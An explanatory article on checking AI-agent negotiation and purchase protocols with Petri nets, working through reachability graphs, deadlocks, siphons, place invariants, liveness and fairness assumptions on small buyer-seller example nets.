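# Petri-net checking of the protocols through which AI agents negotiate and contract

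## Petri nets and protocols between agents

A Petri net is a mathematical model of a process in which several things happen at once and some must wait for others. It is drawn as a diagram of circles and boxes, with counters that move between them. The counters move by exact rules, so a computer can work out every situation the process can reach. For a bargaining or trading protocol, this search shows whether the parties can end up waiting for each other forever, whether any step can never happen, and whether the exchange can run on without finishing. These questions now matter in practice because people and firms have begun to let AI agents bargain and buy for them, and two agents that are waiting for each other will keep waiting unless someone has programmed a way out.

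### The parties and their rules

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, base their account of multiagent systems on this relation. In their account, each agent represents one principal, keeps that principal's decision making private, and interacts with other agents only by sending and receiving messages.

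An agent can be scripted or learned. A scripted agent follows rules written by a programmer, such as "accept any offer under forty euros while stock is low". A learned agent makes its choices with a trained model, such as a large language model (LLM), and nobody has written down what it will do with a given offer. Researchers now study learned agents in trading roles. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, is an open-source simulated market in which LLM agents search and transact for their users. In industry, Google leads work on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for messages between a shopper's agent and a merchant.

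A protocol is a set of rules that determines which party may send which message, and when. Chopra and colleagues illustrate the idea with a purchase. A buyer requests an item and the seller replies with an offer, which the buyer may accept or reject. If the buyer accepts, the seller delivers the item, and then the buyer pays. This protocol has two roles and six kinds of message, and it specifies who may send each. For example, only the seller can send an offer or a delivery. It also constrains content, since the offer must be for the requested item and the payment must equal the offered price.

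The agents, not the Petri net, determine whether the buyer accepts, the price, how patient each side is, the reasons for an answer and the quality of the bargain. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work in which LLM agents negotiating consumer purchases overspent and made unreasonable transactions. An agent can do both while following the protocol perfectly.

Many protocols are specified only informally. UCP consists of data templates, prose and sample exchanges, and Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, found that this left important points ambiguous. They rewrote its checkout procedure in a formal protocol language and built agents based on the result. In their design, a software layer works out which actions the protocol currently allows, and the developer's code, or in principle an LLM, picks one. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) also separates these steps by having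 a programmer supply "decision makers" that select from a set of valid decisions. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a language that similarly separates the structure of message passing from the LLM calls, whose outcomes remain unpredictable. None of these three systems uses Petri nets, but the basic rule of a Petri net makes a similar separation, because it determines which transitions can fire without determining which of them does.

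### Places, transitions and tokens

A net has two kinds of node. A place, drawn as a circle, stands for a condition ("the buyer is still deciding") or a message channel ("an acceptance is on its way"). A transition, drawn as a bar or box, stands for a step. Each arrow runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. A token, drawn as a dot inside a place, means that the condition holds or that a message is waiting there. A marking is a distribution of tokens over all the places. It represents one global state of the protocol, showing where each party stands and which messages are in transit.

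One rule governs how tokens move, and Murata, in *Petri Nets*, a tutorial from 1989, calls it the only rule a newcomer has to learn. It has three parts:

1. A transition t is enabled at a marking M if every place p with an arrow into t holds at least w(p, t) tokens, where w(p, t) is the weight written on that arrow.
2. An enabled transition may or may not fire.
3. If t fires, it takes w(p, t) tokens from each input place and adds w(t, p) tokens to each output place.

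The marking M′ after the firing is therefore M′(p) = M(p) − w(p, t) + w(t, p) for every place p, where a weight is zero if there is no arrow. Murata's first example is the reaction 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. With two tokens each for hydrogen and oxygen, the reaction can fire once, leaving one oxygen token and two water tokens. It cannot fire again because the hydrogen has run out.

When a buyer may accept or reject an offer, both transitions are enabled, but they need the same token, so firing one disables the other. Murata calls this structure a conflict, choice or decision. The net contains the options but no method for choosing between them. The agent that chooses can be a script, a trained model or a human. The diagram is the same in all three cases, but the value of a proof about it depends on who or what is choosing.

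A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from the initial marking. Haddad and Vernadat, in *Analysis Methods for Petri Nets*, define the reachability graph as the graph whose nodes are the reachable markings, with an arc labelled t from M to M′ whenever firing t at M produces M′. A simple algorithm builds the graph by firing each transition enabled at the initial marking separately, recording every new marking, and repeating this from each new marking until no more appear. The algorithm terminates exactly when the net is bounded, meaning that some fixed number caps the tokens any place can ever hold.

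### The purchase net

A small purchase illustrates the whole procedure, starting after the seller has made an offer. As in the textbook version, the buyer pays only after receiving the goods. The one change is that the seller ships only after receiving payment.

The buyer has three places: B0 (deciding), B1 (waiting for the goods) and Bend (finished). The seller also has three: S0 (waiting for an answer), S1 (waiting for payment) and Send (finished). Four more places hold messages between the two parties: acc (acceptance), rej (rejection), pay (payment) and goods (delivery). Six transitions connect these ten places, and every arrow has weight 1.

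| Transition | Whose step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *accept* | buyer | B0 | B1, acc |
| *reject* | buyer | B0 | Bend, rej |
| *hear-accept* | seller | S0, acc | S1 |
| *hear-reject* | seller | S0, rej | Send |
| *ship* | seller | S1, pay | Send, goods |
| *pay* | buyer | B1, goods | Bend, pay |

Here, "pay" in italics means the buyer's step, and "pay" in plain type means the channel that holds the payment for the seller.

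Initially, B0 and S0 hold one token each. No place in this net ever holds more than one token, so the net is 1-safe, a term used in *Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2023) and elsewhere. A marking of a 1-safe net can be written as the set of places that hold a token, so the initial marking is M0 = {B0, S0}.

At M0 the buyer's token enables both *accept* and *reject*. The seller has a token in S0 but cannot act yet, because *hear-accept* also needs a token in acc and *hear-reject* needs one in rej, and both places are empty.

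Suppose the buyer accepts. This removes the token from B0 and puts one token in B1 and another in acc. In the new marking, M1 = {B1, acc, S0}, the buyer is waiting for goods, the acceptance is in transit, and the seller does not yet know of it. Only *hear-accept* is enabled. It consumes the tokens in acc and S0 and puts one in S1, which gives M2 = {B1, S1}. In M2, *ship* needs a token in pay and *pay* needs one in goods. Both channels are empty, so no transition is enabled and this branch of the search stops.

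If the buyer instead rejects at M0, the net reaches M3 = {Bend, rej, S0}, in which the buyer has finished and the rejection has been sent but not received. Only *hear-reject* is enabled, and it leads to M4 = {Bend, Send}. Nothing is enabled there either, and no marking remains unexplored, so the graph is complete.

| Marking | Tokens in | Arcs leading out |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | B0, S0 | *accept* to M1; *reject* to M3 |
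| M1 | B1, acc, S0 | *hear-accept* to M2 |
| M2 | B1, S1 | none |
| M3 | Bend, rej, S0 | *hear-reject* to M4 |
| M4 | Bend, Send | none |

Ten places, each either empty or full, could combine in 1,024 ways, but the rules and the starting point allow only five markings, connected by four arcs. Whether it is acceptable for a purchase to stop at M2 or M4 depends on what the parties meant to achieve, which the arcs do not record.

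### Why one flowchart per party is not enough

A programmer writing the buyer's agent would more naturally draw a flowchart in which the agent decides, then either stops or waits for the goods, pays and stops. The seller's programmer would draw one in which the agent waits for an answer, then either stops or waits for the money, ships and stops. Each chart is sensible by itself, with a route from every box to the end, but neither shows how the two fit together. Three positions for the buyer and three for the seller make nine pairs, of which only five occur in the graph above. For example, the buyer can never be waiting for goods while the seller has closed the file. Neither flowchart is enough to establish that, because it depends on the message places, where one party's output is the other's input.

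In Petri-net terms, a flowchart is a state machine, a net in which every transition has exactly one arrow in and one arrow out. If the net has a single token, only one place is occupied at a time. Murata notes that state machines can represent decisions but not the synchronisation of parallel activities. *Hear-accept* is such a synchronisation, because it can happen only when both the seller is ready and the message has arrived.

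One could instead draw a single flowchart for the whole conversation, with a box for every combination of positions. That works for one buyer and one seller, but it grows badly. A buyer talking to ten sellers, each of whom can be in three positions, would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes for the sellers alone, where a net needs thirty places plus the message channels. (The saving is in the description. A search of the markings may still have to visit the combinations.)

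Flowcharts also tend to hide the effects of delay, and UCP's checkout procedure is a real example. Christie and colleagues point out that it relies on an unstated assumption that the shopper's agent waits for a reply to each request before sending the next. Suppose the agent sends a change to the order and then, without waiting, an instruction to complete it. If the network delays the change, the merchant processes the completion first, and the order may not be what the shopper intended. A Petri net with a separate place for each message would reveal this problem even if nobody had anticipated it. Both places would hold tokens, the merchant's two receiving steps would both be enabled, and the reachability graph would contain both orders of arrival. Chopra and colleagues recommend designing protocols for networks that don't guarantee the order of delivery.

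Their assumptions also allow messages to be lost, which the purchase net does not. A token may stay in acc for any length of time, but only *hear-accept* can remove it. A designer who wants to model lost messages has to add a transition that removes the token without producing another.

### From Petri's thesis to agent conversations

Petri nets grew out of the dissertation that Carl Adam Petri defended at Darmstadt in June 1962, which was translated into English in 1966 as *Communication with automata*. In it, Petri argued that a computer able to grow without limit cannot run on one central clock, so a realistic theory of computing has to start from local steps that occur independently. Brauer and Reisig, in *Carl Adam Petri and "Petri Nets"*, credit the dissertation with the notions of place and transition, and say that nets first appeared in their present form in a talk Petri gave in 1965.

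Researchers on software agents began using Petri nets in earnest around 1999. In May of that year, Cost, Chen and colleagues (1999), in *Modeling agent conversations with colored petri nets*, proposed replacing the finite state machines that most agent systems then used to describe conversations with Petri nets. They objected partly to duplication. In an earlier system called COOL, each arc of the diagram stood for sending a message, receiving one, or both, so two agents in the same conversation needed different automata.

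Cost and colleagues also found fault with their own software, which described conversations with a state machine plus various additions. The additions lay outside the formal model, so no verification method could check them. They used a Petri net to redraw one of these conversations, in which an agent registers with a service and receives a reply, an error or an apology. In the net, they had to specify rules that the state machine had left to the surrounding program, such as the order in which messages must arrive and the alternation of sender and receiver. This makes the diagram busier but allows those rules to be analysed.

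Their second example was a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. The buyer sends a call for proposals and waits for a reply, which may be a proposal, an acceptance, a rejection or a message ending the talks. The buyer then considers how to respond. The buyer's side has a simple timeout in case a message is lost. Because the net is coloured, one copy of it can cover a buyer negotiating with any number of sellers at once.

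In a coloured Petri net the tokens carry data. A token in acc might record the buyer, the seller, the item and the price, and *hear-accept* would then be enabled only if the seller named in the message matched the seller named on the token in S0. A transition can also have a guard, a condition that the data must satisfy before it may fire. For example, a guard on the seller's receipt of the money could require the payment to equal the price in the offer. As long as the data take finitely many values, colours add convenience but no new behaviour, because a plain net can represent the same behaviour with a separate copy of the place for each value. With a few hundred buyers and free choice of price, that plain net would be too large to draw practically.

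By the mid-2000s there were enough different Petri-net models of agent conversations for Gutnik and Kaminka (2006) to compare them in *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing*. They were interested in a program that follows many conversations by listening to the messages, without taking part or seeing inside the agents. They modelled only each agent's role and progress in the conversation. This approach doesn't depend on how the agents were built, so it can also describe exchanges involving learned agents.

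Coloured tokens let a single net track several conversations at once. In one of Gutnik and Kaminka's examples, an agent sends the same message to five others and has so far heard back from two. The marking has three tokens in the place for conversations awaiting a reply, each labelled with a different agent's name, and two tokens in the place for finished ones. Giving each conversation its own copy of the net takes space proportional to M × C, for M kinds of message and C conversations. Gutnik and Kaminka calculate that one shared net with coloured tokens takes space on the order of M + C log C, because the net is stored once and each conversation adds only a token large enough to identify it.

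Gutnik and Kaminka also compared two ways of recording progress. A net can have separate places for each party, as the purchase net does, or one place for each joint state of the whole conversation. Joint states are more compact, and they chose them for their own design, assuming that some underlying mechanism guarantees delivery and keeps the parties synchronized. However, a joint-state net does not show messages in transit. If the purchase net were redrawn this way, it would lose M1 and M3, in which one party has sent a message that the other has not yet received, and only three markings would remain. This is reasonable for a listener who wants to know how far a conversation has got, but a designer looking for timing errors needs the missing markings.

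## Deadlocks, dead steps and forbidden states

The search of the purchase net found two dead markings, which are markings where no transition can fire. M4 = {Bend, Send} follows a rejection and is an acceptable end. In M2 = {B1, S1}, the buyer and the seller wait for each other, which is not an acceptable end. The graph does not record this difference, so the designer has to list the intended ends, and a deadlock is then a dead marking that is not on the list. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every reachable marking without an enabled transition as a deadlock, so by its definition every protocol that finishes has a deadlock.

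### Safety properties

"The parties never get stuck" is a safety property. The term comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which divides what one might prove about a program with several processes into two classes. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport wanted proofs because processes that run at their own speeds can interleave in too many ways to test.

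*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition of a safety property. A run is an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property is a set of runs. P is a safety property if, for every run σ not in P, there is some i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite sequence of states β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. This means that a run that violates the property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

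"The seller never ships before the buyer has paid" passes this test, because any run that violates it contains a specific shipment that broke the rule, and a later payment doesn't undo the violation. "The buyer eventually receives the goods" fails the test, because the goods might still come no matter how long the buyer has waited. It is a liveness property, and checking it requires other methods.

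Alpern and Schneider give freedom from deadlock and first-come-first-served as examples of safety properties. In the second, the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. By their definition, every violation of a safety property has a finite counterexample, a run that a designer can print and replay.

In a later note on the 1977 paper, Lamport admits that he stole the terms "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, where they mean something else. A Petri net is called safe if it is 1-safe, and 1-safety is only one of many safety properties in Lamport's sense. The purchase net is 1-safe and still deadlocks.

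### Four questions about a reachability graph

Once the graph is complete, a designer can check it for four different faults.

| Question | What to look for | Result for the purchase net |
|---|---|---|
| Can the parties get stuck? | a marking with no arc out that is not an intended end | yes, at M2 |
| Is any step impossible? | a transition that labels no arc | yes, *ship* and *pay* |
| Can a forbidden state arise? | a marking that fits the designer's description | no, for the example below |
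| Can tokens pile up without limit? | a marking followed later by a strictly larger one | no |

Haddad and Vernadat describe a transition that can never fire as a frequent modelling error. It is a different kind of fault from a deadlock. "*Ship* never fires" is a safety property that the purchase net satisfies, although the designer wanted it to be false. So no single run can prove that a transition is dead. The proof requires either the whole reachability graph or an argument that covers every run.

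A description of a forbidden state usually specifies only a few places. For example, if the buyer must never be left waiting for goods after the seller has closed the file, every marking with tokens in both B1 and Send is forbidden, whatever the other places hold. Murata uses the term "submarking reachability problem" for deciding whether a net can reach such a marking. None of the purchase net's five reachable markings has tokens in both B1 and Send.

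The purchase net can't accumulate tokens either, but it could if a waiting buyer were able to send reminders. A new transition, *remind*, would take the token from B1, put it back, and add a token to a new channel, rem. The net could then go from {B1, S1} to {B1, S1, rem}, which has the same tokens plus one more. Extra tokens never disable a transition in an ordinary Petri net, so the buyer could keep sending reminders and the channel would fill without limit. Haddad and Vernadat prove that a net is unbounded exactly when some run passes through a marking and later through a strictly larger one, so a search can stop as soon as it finds such a pair. Murata's version of the search writes ω, for "as many as you like", in the growing place and continues, which keeps the result finite. In a real system, an unbounded channel means that some buffer may overflow.

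The reminders also change the result of the deadlock check. The marking {B1, S1} is no longer dead, because *remind* is always enabled there, but the purchase is no closer to completion.

### The counterexample

The path from M0 to M2, *accept* and then *hear-accept*, serves as a bug report because it gives the designer the exact steps that lead to the deadlock. If the search explores all markings one step from M0 before any that are two steps away, and so on, the first path it finds to a deadlock is a shortest one.

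This deadlock would be hard to miss in testing, since every accepted offer leads to it. Others depend on timing. Haddad and Vernadat work through a net in which two processes share two resources, A and B. Each process takes both resources, one at a time and in either order, and then finishes. If one process takes A and the other takes B, each waits for what the other holds. But a process that takes both before the other moves will finish normally, and this can repeat forever, so a long test might never reach the deadlock. The net also has no dead transition that would reveal the problem, because every step occurs in some run. A similar deadlock can occur in bargaining when two agents send each other an offer at the same moment and each then waits for an answer to its own.

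The net in their example has no deadlock with one process, but adding a second creates one. A protocol that passes the check with one buyer may therefore fail with two, so the designer has to repeat the check with the number of parties that will actually take part.

Koussios and colleagues tested how well language models can analyse a net without running a search, using 1,600 generated questions at each of three levels of difficulty. The questions covered deadlocks, dead transitions and boundedness, as well as counting reachable markings and finding the fewest steps to a goal. The best score was 96.8% on the easy nets and 77.8% on the hard ones, where guessing gives about 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the score on the hard nets at its highest effort setting, and newer models have come out since. A small program can compute the exact answers, and Koussios and colleagues used one in checking their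 answer key, so a model that helps to design a protocol would do better to run such a program too.

### An explanation without a search

The search establishes that *ship* and *pay* are dead, but the reason is easier to see from the diagram. The only transition that puts a token in the pay channel is the buyer's *pay*, which takes one from the goods channel. The only transition that puts a token in the goods channel is *ship*, which takes one from the pay channel. Both channels start empty, so neither transition can ever fire.

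A siphon is a non-empty set S of places such that every transition that adds a token to S also removes one from it. Formally, •S ⊆ S•, where •S is the set of transitions with an arrow into some place of S, and S• is the set of transitions with an arrow out of some place of S. An empty siphon stays empty forever, because any transition that could add a token to it would first have to remove one.

The siphon {pay, goods} is empty at the start, so neither *ship* nor *pay* can ever fire. A buyer who has accepted can leave B1 only through *pay*, so no accepted purchase can ever finish. This proof takes a few lines and no search, and it holds however large the rest of the net is, provided that nothing else adds tokens to the two channels. It uses Lamport's general method for safety properties, which is to find a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, in this case that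 both channels are empty.

In a net whose arrows all have weight 1 and whose transitions all have at least one input place, the empty places at any deadlock form a siphon. This is because every transition lacks a token in some input place, so every transition draws on the set of empty places. A designer can therefore search for deadlocks by looking for siphons that start empty or can become empty. However, a net with an empty siphon is not necessarily deadlocked. The siphon {pay, goods} is empty at M0, where the buyer can still reject the offer and bring the purchase to a proper end.

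(Readers who go to the older literature should know that it often calls a siphon a "deadlock", as Haddad and Vernadat still do. Murata prefers "siphon" because computer scientists use the other word for circular waiting.)

### Invariants and the state equation

The same two channels illustrate another shortcut. *Ship* moves a token from pay to goods, *pay* moves one from goods to pay, and no other transition touches either place. The total number of tokens in the two channels therefore never changes. A weighted sum of tokens that no transition changes is a place invariant, and it gives an equation that holds in every reachable marking. Four such equations for the purchase net are:

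- M(S0) + M(S1) + M(Send) = 1
- M(pay) + M(goods) = 0
- M(S0) = M(B0) + M(acc) + M(rej)
- M(B1) = M(acc) + M(S1) + M(goods)

One can verify each equation by checking that it holds at M0 and that each of the six transitions changes both sides by the same amount. The last equation, for example, means that when a buyer is waiting for goods, an acceptance is in transit, the seller is waiting for payment, or the goods are on the way.

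Together these equations prove that the forbidden state with tokens in B1 and Send is unreachable, which the two separate flowcharts could not establish. Suppose both places held a token. By the equation for the seller's places, S0 and S1 would be empty. If S0 is empty, the third equation requires acc to be empty too. With acc and S1 both empty, the equation for B1 requires a token in goods, but the two channels together hold none, so this marking cannot arise.

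Invariants come from a general equation. Let C be the table with one row for each place and one column for each transition, where C(p, t) = w(t, p) − w(p, t) is the net change that t makes to p. If a run from M0 to M fires each transition t exactly x(t) times, then adding up all the changes gives

M = M0 + C·x.

Murata calls this the state equation. A place invariant is a list of weights y, one for each place, with yᵀC = 0. Multiplying the state equation by yᵀ removes the last term and leaves yᵀM = yᵀM0. Haddad and Vernadat find such weights by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations.

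If the equation has no solution x in non-negative whole numbers for a marking M, no run reaches M. If it has a solution, M may still be unreachable, because x gives only the number of times each transition fires, not the order. Suppose the purchase net has an extra place, sold, where *ship* also leaves a token to record the sale. One firing each of *accept*, *hear-accept*, *ship* and *pay* adds one token to the pay and goods channels and removes one from each, and the total comes to {Bend, Send, sold}, a completed purchase. The equation therefore has a solution for this marking, but no run reaches it, because *ship* needs a payment that the buyer makes only after delivery, and so *ship* is dead.

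So a designer can use the state equation to rule out a suspected fault in a protocol, but not to confirm it. The equation can also do things that a search can't. Haddad and Vernadat apply it to a database that up to k readers may use at once and that a writer must have to itself. A reader takes one of k permits, and a writer takes all k. In every reachable marking, the number of active readers plus the number of free permits plus k times the number of active writers equals k. There is therefore never more than one active writer, and never an active writer together with an active reader, whatever k is. A search would have to treat each value of k separately, and an ordinary search of this net would never finish, because any number of readers and writers may be waiting.

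### The repaired purchase

The siphon also shows that one of the two channels needs a source of tokens outside the pair. The simplest way to provide one is to have the buyer pay first. B1 now means the buyer has accepted and is about to pay, and a new place, B2, means the buyer has paid and is waiting for the goods. The old *pay* transition becomes two, and the other five transitions stay the same.

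| Transition | Whose step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pay* | buyer | B1 | B2, pay |
| *receive* | buyer | B2, goods | Bend |

The same search as before, starting from {B0, S0}, gives eight markings and nine arcs.

| Marking | Tokens in | Arcs leading out |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | B0, S0 | *accept* to R1; *reject* to R6 |
| R1 | B1, acc, S0 | *hear-accept* to R2; *pay* to R3 |
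| R2 | B1, S1 | *pay* to R4 |
| R3 | B2, acc, pay, S0 | *hear-accept* to R4 |
| R4 | B2, pay, S1 | *ship* to R5 |
| R5 | B2, goods, Send | *receive* to R7 |
| R6 | Bend, rej, S0 | *hear-reject* to R7 |
| R7 | Bend, Send | none |

The only dead marking is R7, the intended end. All seven transitions appear on some arc, so none is dead. No place holds more than one token. The designer might worry that the seller could close the file while a payment is still in the channel. That would require tokens in both pay and Send, and no marking in the table has both.

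The old deadlock {B1, S1} is still reachable, as R2, but the protocol can now continue from it. The set {pay, goods} is no longer a siphon, because *pay* takes a token from B1. Any siphon that contains both channels must also include B1 and therefore B0, which holds a token at the start.

The designer may not have expected marking R3, in which the buyer has sent the payment right after the acceptance and the seller has read neither. This is harmless in the net because the payment stays in its channel until the seller has dealt with the acceptance. A real merchant's program would also have to hold an early payment rather than discard it.

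This repair is less clearly good for the buyer. In R4 the buyer has paid and the seller can ship, but the net does not force the seller to do so. The *ship* transition also takes the payment and sends the goods in a single step. The repaired net satisfies M(B2) = M(pay) + M(goods), so while the buyer waits, either the payment is still in the channel or the goods are on their way. None of the eight markings represents a seller who takes the payment and sends nothing, because the designer drew no transition for it.

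The original net deadlocked because neither party would risk acting first. Having the buyer pay first removes the deadlock but puts the risk on the buyer. The designer could instead have put the risk on the seller by having the seller ship first and collect the money afterwards, as in the textbook purchase. That net has seven markings, no dead transitions and {Bend, Send} as its only dead marking. Having a third party hold the money in escrow would divide the risk differently. Both two-party repairs pass the same checks, so the checks give the buyer's principal no reason to prefer either one and leave open whether it is fair to ask the buyer to pay first.

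## Liveness and negotiations that never end

Both repaired purchases must eventually stop, because no series of steps in them leads back to an earlier marking. Bargaining can go on indefinitely, because each party can answer the other's offer with a counter-offer. A small net for this has one token that moves between four places: start, B (the buyer's turn), S (the seller's turn) and done.

| Transition | Whose step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
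|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | seller | start | B |
| *buyer-accepts* | buyer | B | done |
| *buyer-counters* | buyer | B | S |
| *seller-accepts* | seller | S | done |
| *seller-counters* | seller | S | B |

Since the parties take turns, the net has one place for each joint state and leaves out messages in transit. Its reachability graph has five arcs and four markings: {start}, {B}, {S} and {done}. The net has no deadlock, because the only dead marking is {done}, the intended end. Every transition can fire, and no place ever holds more than one token. Even so, the two parties can go on making counter-offers forever.

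A livelock is a run that continues forever without reaching its goal. The bargaining net has one, although whoever has the turn could end the talks by accepting. The first purchase net with reminders also had one, which neither party could end.

### What a liveness property is

"The talks eventually end" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P. An agent could still accept after a thousand counter-offers, so nobody can conclude from a finite log of the talks, however long, that the property has failed.

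The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the protocol can't produce, so whether a requirement is a liveness property doesn't depend on the protocol. "The buyer eventually receives the goods" is a liveness property even for the first purchase net, which fails to meet it because no buyer ever receives anything.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the seller ships, but not before the buyer has paid" combines one of each. An invariant can prove the safety part, but a proof of the liveness part usually relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The bargaining net has no such quantity, because two counter-offers bring it back to the marking it started from.

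### Live transitions

Petri-net theory uses the word "live" for something else. It grades each transition t on five levels.

| Level | Meaning | In the bargaining net |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (dead) | no run fires t | none |
| L1 | some run fires t at least once | all five |
| L2 | for every number k, some run fires t at least k times | the two counter-offers |
| L3 | some run fires t infinitely often | the two counter-offers |
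| L4 (live) | from every reachable marking, some continuation fires t | none |

L4 implies L3, which implies L2, which implies L1. In a bounded net, L2 and L3 are equivalent, because a transition that fires more times than there are reachable markings must fire twice from the same marking, and the steps in between can then repeat forever.

Haddad and Vernadat give a test for L4 on a finite reachability graph. It uses each set of markings that can all reach one another and that no arc leaves. The net is live exactly when every transition labels an arc inside every such set. In the bargaining net, {done} is such a set and contains no arcs, so no transition is live. The same holds for any protocol that can finish.

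A live net can still lack the liveness property its designer wants. Suppose we add a transition *reopen* from done back to start, so that the parties can negotiate another item after each deal. Every marking can now reach every other, so all six transitions are live, but the first negotiation may still never end. The repaired purchase has the wanted property without being live. Nothing can fire after {Bend, Send}, so none of its transitions is live, but every run that continues as long as a transition can fire reaches that marking.

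Lamport (2024) remarks in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Petri-net liveness "is not a correctness property". He uses the term for a property that is true or false of a single run. Whether a transition is live depends on all the other ways a run could have continued.

### Temporal operators and the search for a loop

Temporal logic can express both kinds of requirement. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977. Lamport recalls that he and Susan Owicki soon realized it offered a better way to prove liveness than the method in his own 1977 paper.

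A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run of a net. F p means that p holds at some point, and G p means that p holds at every point from now on. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds without interruption from some point on. A net satisfies a formula if all its runs do. The requirement that the talks eventually end is written F done. For a marketplace that should never stop, a better requirement is G(opened ⇒ F ended), meaning that every negotiation that opens also ends.

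Computation tree logic (CTL) adds A for "on every continuation" and E for "on some continuation". AF done requires the talks to end on every run, as F done does in LTL. AG EF done requires only that, from every reachable marking, some continuation leads to done. LTL cannot express this property, because it depends on continuations that the run did not take.

The bargaining net satisfies AG EF done and violates AF done. A model checker, a program that decides whether a model satisfies such formulas, can prove the first result by working backwards from {done}. It reaches {B} and {S} in one step and {start} in two. These are all the reachable markings, so the talks can still end from any point. Haddad and Vernadat call a marking that can be reached from every reachable marking a home state.

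To test AF done, the checker removes {done} from the graph and searches the rest for a loop or a dead marking. A depth-first search keeps a list of the markings on its current path, and an arc back to one of them closes a loop. Here the search goes from {start} to {B} to {S}, then finds the arc back to {B}. The checker prints the counterexample as a path, *open*, followed by a loop, *buyer-counters* and *seller-counters* repeated forever. When the graph is finite, an infinite run must return to some marking, so an infinite counterexample can always be given in this form. Haddad and Vernadat prove that a bounded net has an infinite run exactly when its reachability graph has a loop.

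### Progress and fairness

A designer who thinks no real buyer and seller would carry on like this has to state an assumption about how the parties behave to exclude such runs, because the firing rule defines only what they may do.

The weakest common assumption is progress, which means that a run does not stop while some transition is enabled. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) point out that no interesting liveness property holds without it and that LTL and CTL normally have it built in. They consider it safe for ordinary systems. But it can be a strong assumption between separate firms, because in the repaired purchase it means that the seller will ship once the buyer has sent the money.

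Progress doesn't help with endless haggling, which never stops. That takes a fairness assumption, and there are two standard strengths:

- Weak fairness: if t is enabled without interruption from some point on, then t fires infinitely often, or FG enabled(t) ⇒ GF fires(t).
- Strong fairness: if t is enabled infinitely often, then t fires infinitely often, or GF enabled(t) ⇒ GF fires(t).

While the parties haggle, the marking alternates between {B} and {S}. *Buyer-accepts* is enabled at {B} and disabled at {S}, and *seller-accepts* also alternates between enabled and disabled. Neither stays continuously enabled, so weak fairness permits the endless run. Strong fairness excludes it because both acceptances are enabled infinitely often but never fire.

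This result depends on how the designer groups the transitions. Van Glabbeek and Höfner define fairness for sets of transitions, called tasks, and compare six ways of choosing them, each with a weak and a strong form. If the two acceptances form one task, "accept", that task is enabled at both {B} and {S}, and weak fairness is enough to end the talks. If each party's transitions form a task, endless haggling satisfies even strong fairness, since both parties keep acting. A claim that a protocol terminates "assuming fairness" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

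Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, on a finite graph with each transition treated as its own task, strong fairness guarantees that a run reaches done exactly when AG EF done holds. Suppose AG EF done holds but a strongly fair run never reaches done. The run can't stop early, because some step towards done is always enabled, so it visits some marking of the finite graph infinitely often. The first step on a shortest route from there to done is enabled infinitely often, so it fires infinitely often, and the run also visits the next marking on the route infinitely often. Repeating the argument brings the run to done, which is a contradiction. No usable fairness assumption could prove more, because fairness can't bring a run to done from a marking with no route there.

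AG EF done is therefore also the test for whether the talks end under the most generous assumption about the parties, though that assumption may not be warranted. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's example, Bob keeps calling Alice, who each time can answer or do something else. Standard fairness assumptions imply that she eventually answers, although she may not want to talk to him. In a similar example in *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021), fairness implies that Alice eventually eats both of the breakfasts on offer, even if she is a vegetarian and always chooses the jam. Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept fairness for a program that resends a message over an unreliable channel, but call it unwarranted by default. Accepting an offer is much more like answering the phone than resending a message.

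They propose a weaker assumption called justness: once a step is enabled, at least one of the parties it needs will eventually do something. In the bargaining net, this means whoever has the turn will eventually answer, though possibly always with a counter-offer. Justness also excludes some runs that the progress assumption allows. If two separate pairs trade in one market and one pair haggles forever, the run satisfies progress even if a seller in the other pair has been paid and never ships. Justness excludes that run, but it still allows the first pair to haggle forever.

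### How likely endless talks are

A simple probabilistic model leaves out what the parties want and assumes that each turn has the same chance p of acceptance. The chance that the talks outlast n turns is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, about 0.5% of talks outlast 50 turns, and the chance that they never end is zero. This agrees with another result of van Glabbeek and Höfner, who show that a run reaches its goal with probability one, for every way of giving the transitions fixed positive probabilities, exactly when strong fairness of transitions guarantees it.

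Those probabilities may depend only on the current marking. An agent that can read the whole conversation may grow less willing as it goes on. Suppose the chance of acceptance on turn k is 1/(k+1)², which gives 25% on the first turn, 11% on the second and 6% on the third. Each factor 1 − 1/(k+1)² equals k(k+2)/(k+1)², and most of the terms cancel when one multiplies the factors together. The chance of outlasting n turns is then

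(n + 2) / (2(n + 1)),

which falls towards one half. Half of all such talks never end, although every single turn could have ended them.

| Chance of acceptance on turn k | Still talking after 10 turns | After 50 turns | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1) | 9% | 2% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1)² | 55% | 51% | 50% |

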